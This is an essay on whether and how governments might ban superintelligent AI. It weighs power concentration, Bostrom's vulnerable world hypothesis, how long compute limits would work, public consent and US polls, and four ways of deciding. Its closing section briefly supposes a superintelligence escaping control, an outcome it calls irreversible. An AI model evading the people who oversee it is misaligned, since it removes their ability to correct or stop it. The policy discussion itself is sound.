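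The agency would mostly monitor companies, not private citizens. But it would need wide discretion, because the bill forbids systems that "surpass human intelligence" and no agreed test for that exists. A president could appoint someone who used this discretion to favour friendly companies, or could prolong the pause by preventing the agency from finishing its rules.

A ban can also protect whoever is already ahead. MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep using existing AI systems but forbid new training runs above about a quarter of the compute used for DeepSeek-R1. Newcomers could not legally match today's best systems using today's methods, so the companies that own those systems would face less competition. A higher limit, set at the level of the best existing systems, would increase competition, because rivals could catch up while the leaders were held at the limit.

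Power would be most concentrated under a ban that exempted a single project. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent for such a project. As Bostrom recounts in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), many of its scientists justified joining on the grounds that Nazi Germany might get the bomb first, but they continued after Germany's defeat. The physicist Leo Szilard argued unsuccessfully for demonstrating the bomb over an unpopulated area instead of a city. After the war, many of the scientists favoured international control of atomic energy, but by then they had little influence over policy.

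A single AI project would have no competitor to beat, which might make it more careful. But Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, points out that even a perfectly obedient superintelligence could do enormous damage if it served a dictator or a doomsday cult. He sees the fundamental issue as how much power a superintelligence gives its user or itself. Progress on controlling AI would not solve this problem, and might make it worse by giving the project's owners a tool they could rely on.

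### Bostrom's urn of inventions

In the same 2019 paper, Bostrom asks what governments would have to do if some invention were too dangerous for the world as it is now. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black one mainly by luck.

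Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis states that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing terrible crimes, and countries cannot reliably cooperate when their vital interests conflict. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop in global output of more than 50% that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

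| Vulnerability | Bostrom's example | Why disaster follows | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | A nuclear bomb that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery | Among so many people, some would use it | Preventive policing |
| Type 2a | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker almost unharmed | Powerful states gain by striking first | Global governance |
| Type 2b | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Many people each gain from doing a little harm | Global governance, sometimes with policing |
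| Type 0 | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | Careful people overlook a hidden danger | More caution, if later users are cautious too |

Ordinary law enforcement relies on deterrence, so it could not deal with the homemade bomb. Bostrom thinks more than one person in a million may be impossible to deter, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. States would have to stop them before they acted. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software looks for suspicious activity, and officers review what it finds. A government might need to build such a system in advance, since warning could come only days or hours before the disaster.

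Bostrom does not recommend building it and makes no overall judgement. He warns briefly that surveillance could help despots protect themselves from rebellion, and that a world government would be a single point of failure, because a harmful ideology that captured it might never lose power. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), doubted that technology was making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warned against relying too much on governance.

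Today's race to build advanced AI looks most like type 2a, and Bostrom mentions AI as a possible source of this type. He imagines that the Manhattan Project's scientists had calculated a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and that ten more years of study would have settled the question. Their leaders would have wanted everyone to wait, but they might have gone ahead for fear that a 1% risk would not deter Hitler.

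The remedy for that kind of danger is an agreement between states, with inspections. Watching every citizen would not help much, and Bostrom thinks stronger control at home could even make conflict between states worse. Advanced AI would become a type 1 danger only if small groups could build it, and a ban might then require something like the Panopticon.

### How long a ban could stay narrow

In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares reply to the charge that a ban would be totalitarian. They note that governments already forbid dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons, and that nuclear arms treaties did not lead to totalitarianism. They argue that banning one research programme would greatly affect the AI industry but hardly change the state's power. Their ban would also apply to governments, so no state could build a superintelligence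 for itself.

This is a good answer as long as training a leading system takes huge numbers of specialized chips and a lot of electricity, because inspectors can watch data centres and leave everyone else alone. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this condition. They write that meaningful AI development might be possible on a consumer laptop in ten years if people keep improving chips and algorithms, so they want to stop both kinds of improvement.

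A rough calculation gives similar timing. Suppose dangerous training would take 100,000 H100 chips today, and the number needed falls by a factor of three each year. After about eight years 16 chips would be enough, and after ten and a half years a single chip would be. If a research ban cut progress to a third of its speed, these times would grow to about 24 and 31 years. Governments that banned only large training runs might therefore have to watch individual chip owners within about a decade. They could delay this by restricting research, but that would mean limiting what scientists may publish.

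The comparison with arms control also has a weakness, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky and Soares reject that kind of exemption for AI, but the most powerful countries might cite the treaty as a precedent and demand one.

### Whether anyone has agreed to the risk

Critics of the present arrangement can object to it even if the companies make good decisions. Their argument is about legitimacy.

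1. Building advanced AI exposes everyone to a risk of death, and nobody can opt out.
2. It is wrong to impose a serious risk on people who cannot opt out unless they, or bodies that represent them, have consented.
3. Neither the people exposed to this risk nor any body that represents them has consented to it.

Therefore it is wrong to build advanced AI, at least until they consent.

Nuclear history shows why people might care whether only a few actors make such decisions. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller realized that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Los Alamos laboratory, ordered calculations, which indicated that it would not. The scientists were right, but a few people had secretly settled a question about everyone's survival. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo test to release 6 megatons, but it released 15 because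 they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not add to the explosion. Fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, none of whom could have been asked beforehand because the test was secret.

The second premise is too strong if it requires every person's consent. Drivers and airlines endanger bystanders without asking each of them, but legislatures have authorized those risks, which are small and mostly shared by people who also benefit. For a risk of extinction, authorization by representatives seems the minimum, but it is unclear who those representatives would be. The United States has about 4% of the world's population, so an act of Congress would leave out nearly everyone. An agreement among most of the world's governments would come closer to representing everyone, although many of those governments are not elected.

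The argument is a stronger case for a moratorium that lasts until people consent than for a permanent ban. If the world's people agreed to take the risk, the objection would no longer apply, however large the risk.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Polls are weak evidence of consent, but they give some idea of whether people would consent. The results depend heavily on what alternative the pollsters offer.

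| Poll | Sample | What pollsters asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on AI more powerful than today's | 66% standards, 21% ban |
| Same poll | Same sample | A ban on AI more powerful than today's until research proves it safe, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| Same poll | Same sample | Whether developers must show they can control smarter-than-human AI before they build it | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
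| Data for Progress, September 2026 | More than 1,300 likely voters | Whether to support a temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |

The AI Policy Institute recruited its respondents from opt-in online panels and gives a margin of error of 4.2 percentage points. Three times as many people chose a ban over no regulation as chose a ban over mandatory standards. The institute interprets this more as a rejection of no rules than as a call for prohibition. By the same reasoning, some of the 68% who backed Sanders and Casar's bill might have preferred strict standards if the pollsters had offered them.

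Other polls also suggest that Americans prefer caution to prohibition. In an Associated Press-NORC poll in late September, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Politico found that 48% favoured pausing more advanced models and 31% favoured continuing, as Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it. But superintelligence may be an exception, because over half of US voters in another survey opposed companies building it at all, according to *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026).

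Few Americans trust the companies that now make the decision. In a poll of 2,257 likely voters for the campaign group Demand Progress, 8% of Democrats, 9% of independents and 18% of Republicans trusted companies to give safety enough priority, according to ScheerPost (2025). Americans don't have much confidence in the politicians who would run a ban either. According to Pointer, 23% trust the Democrats to handle AI better, 21% trust the Republicans and 39% trust neither party.

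These polls surveyed only Americans. They suggest that the American public has not agreed to a race for superintelligence, but they don't measure what the other 96% of humanity would accept.

### Whether a majority may refuse for the sick

A transhumanist could answer that majorities should not decide this. More called holding back possible treatments a "deliberate indulgence of continued suffering". Democracies protect some individual rights against majorities, and a right to treatment that might save one's life seems a good candidate for such protection. On this view, healthy voters who refuse a cure for themselves may not deny it to the dying.

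The comparison works for treatments that endanger only the patient. Many people think a dying man should be free to take an untested drug that might kill him, but few would let him take one with a 5% chance of starting an epidemic that killed everyone in his city. Voters who support a ban would also be giving up their own future cures, unlike a majority that denies a minority something it keeps for itself.

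People who are dying now lose far more from a delay than everyone else, and they are too few to win a vote. Their case against a ban is strongest if the ban is permanent or so broad that it also stops narrow medical AI. A government that imposed a moratorium could answer part of that case by funding other medical research in the meantime.

Bostrom's model of the best time to launch superintelligence implies that old people should want it sooner, because they have less time to wait. Two polls show little sign that they do. In the Associated Press-NORC poll, 60% of people aged 60 or over wanted AI to slow down, compared with 70% of those under 30. The AI Policy Institute found the opposite age pattern, with 73% of voters aged 65 or over more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. Most older people leaned toward caution in both polls, but neither question mentioned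 cures, so some might answer differently if told what they could gain.

### Four ways to decide

Besides banning advanced AI or allowing open competition, governments could license a few companies to build it, or set up one international project and forbid all others.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who can object | Whether people can reverse the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open competition | The leaders of a few companies | Staff, customers and investors; governments when they choose to step in | A company can withdraw a model from its own servers, but nobody can recall a published one |
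| Licensed firms | A regulator and the firms it approves | Courts, legislators and rejected applicants | The regulator can revoke a licence before launch |
| One international project | Its member governments and directors | Member governments; citizens only through them | Members can close it until it succeeds, but perhaps not afterwards |
| A ban | The governments that agree to it and their inspectors | Voters and courts in democracies; few people elsewhere | Governments can lift it, but people will have died waiting and the surveillance may remain |

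If anyone launched a superintelligence that escaped control, the choice would be irreversible under all four.

Open competition offers the most ways to object to a launch, but none of them reliably stops one. It also spreads power only while nobody has won, so if a small lead quickly became decisive, one company or country would end up in charge, much as it would with a single project.

Licensing adds a body that can refuse permission. This would be an improvement if the regulator were independent, but companies that already spend tens of millions of dollars on elections would have a strong incentive to influence it. An international project would give more governments a say than either of these arrangements. However, if it succeeded, it would also create the most powerful single institution, and its members might no longer be able to control it.

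The enforcers of a ban could forbid superintelligence but would have none to use themselves. They would have much less power than a successful developer might gain, provided that the ban binds governments too and nobody breaks it in secret. A ban could concentrate power more than open competition does if it exempted one government's laboratory, or if training became so cheap that inspectors had to watch everyone who owned a computer.
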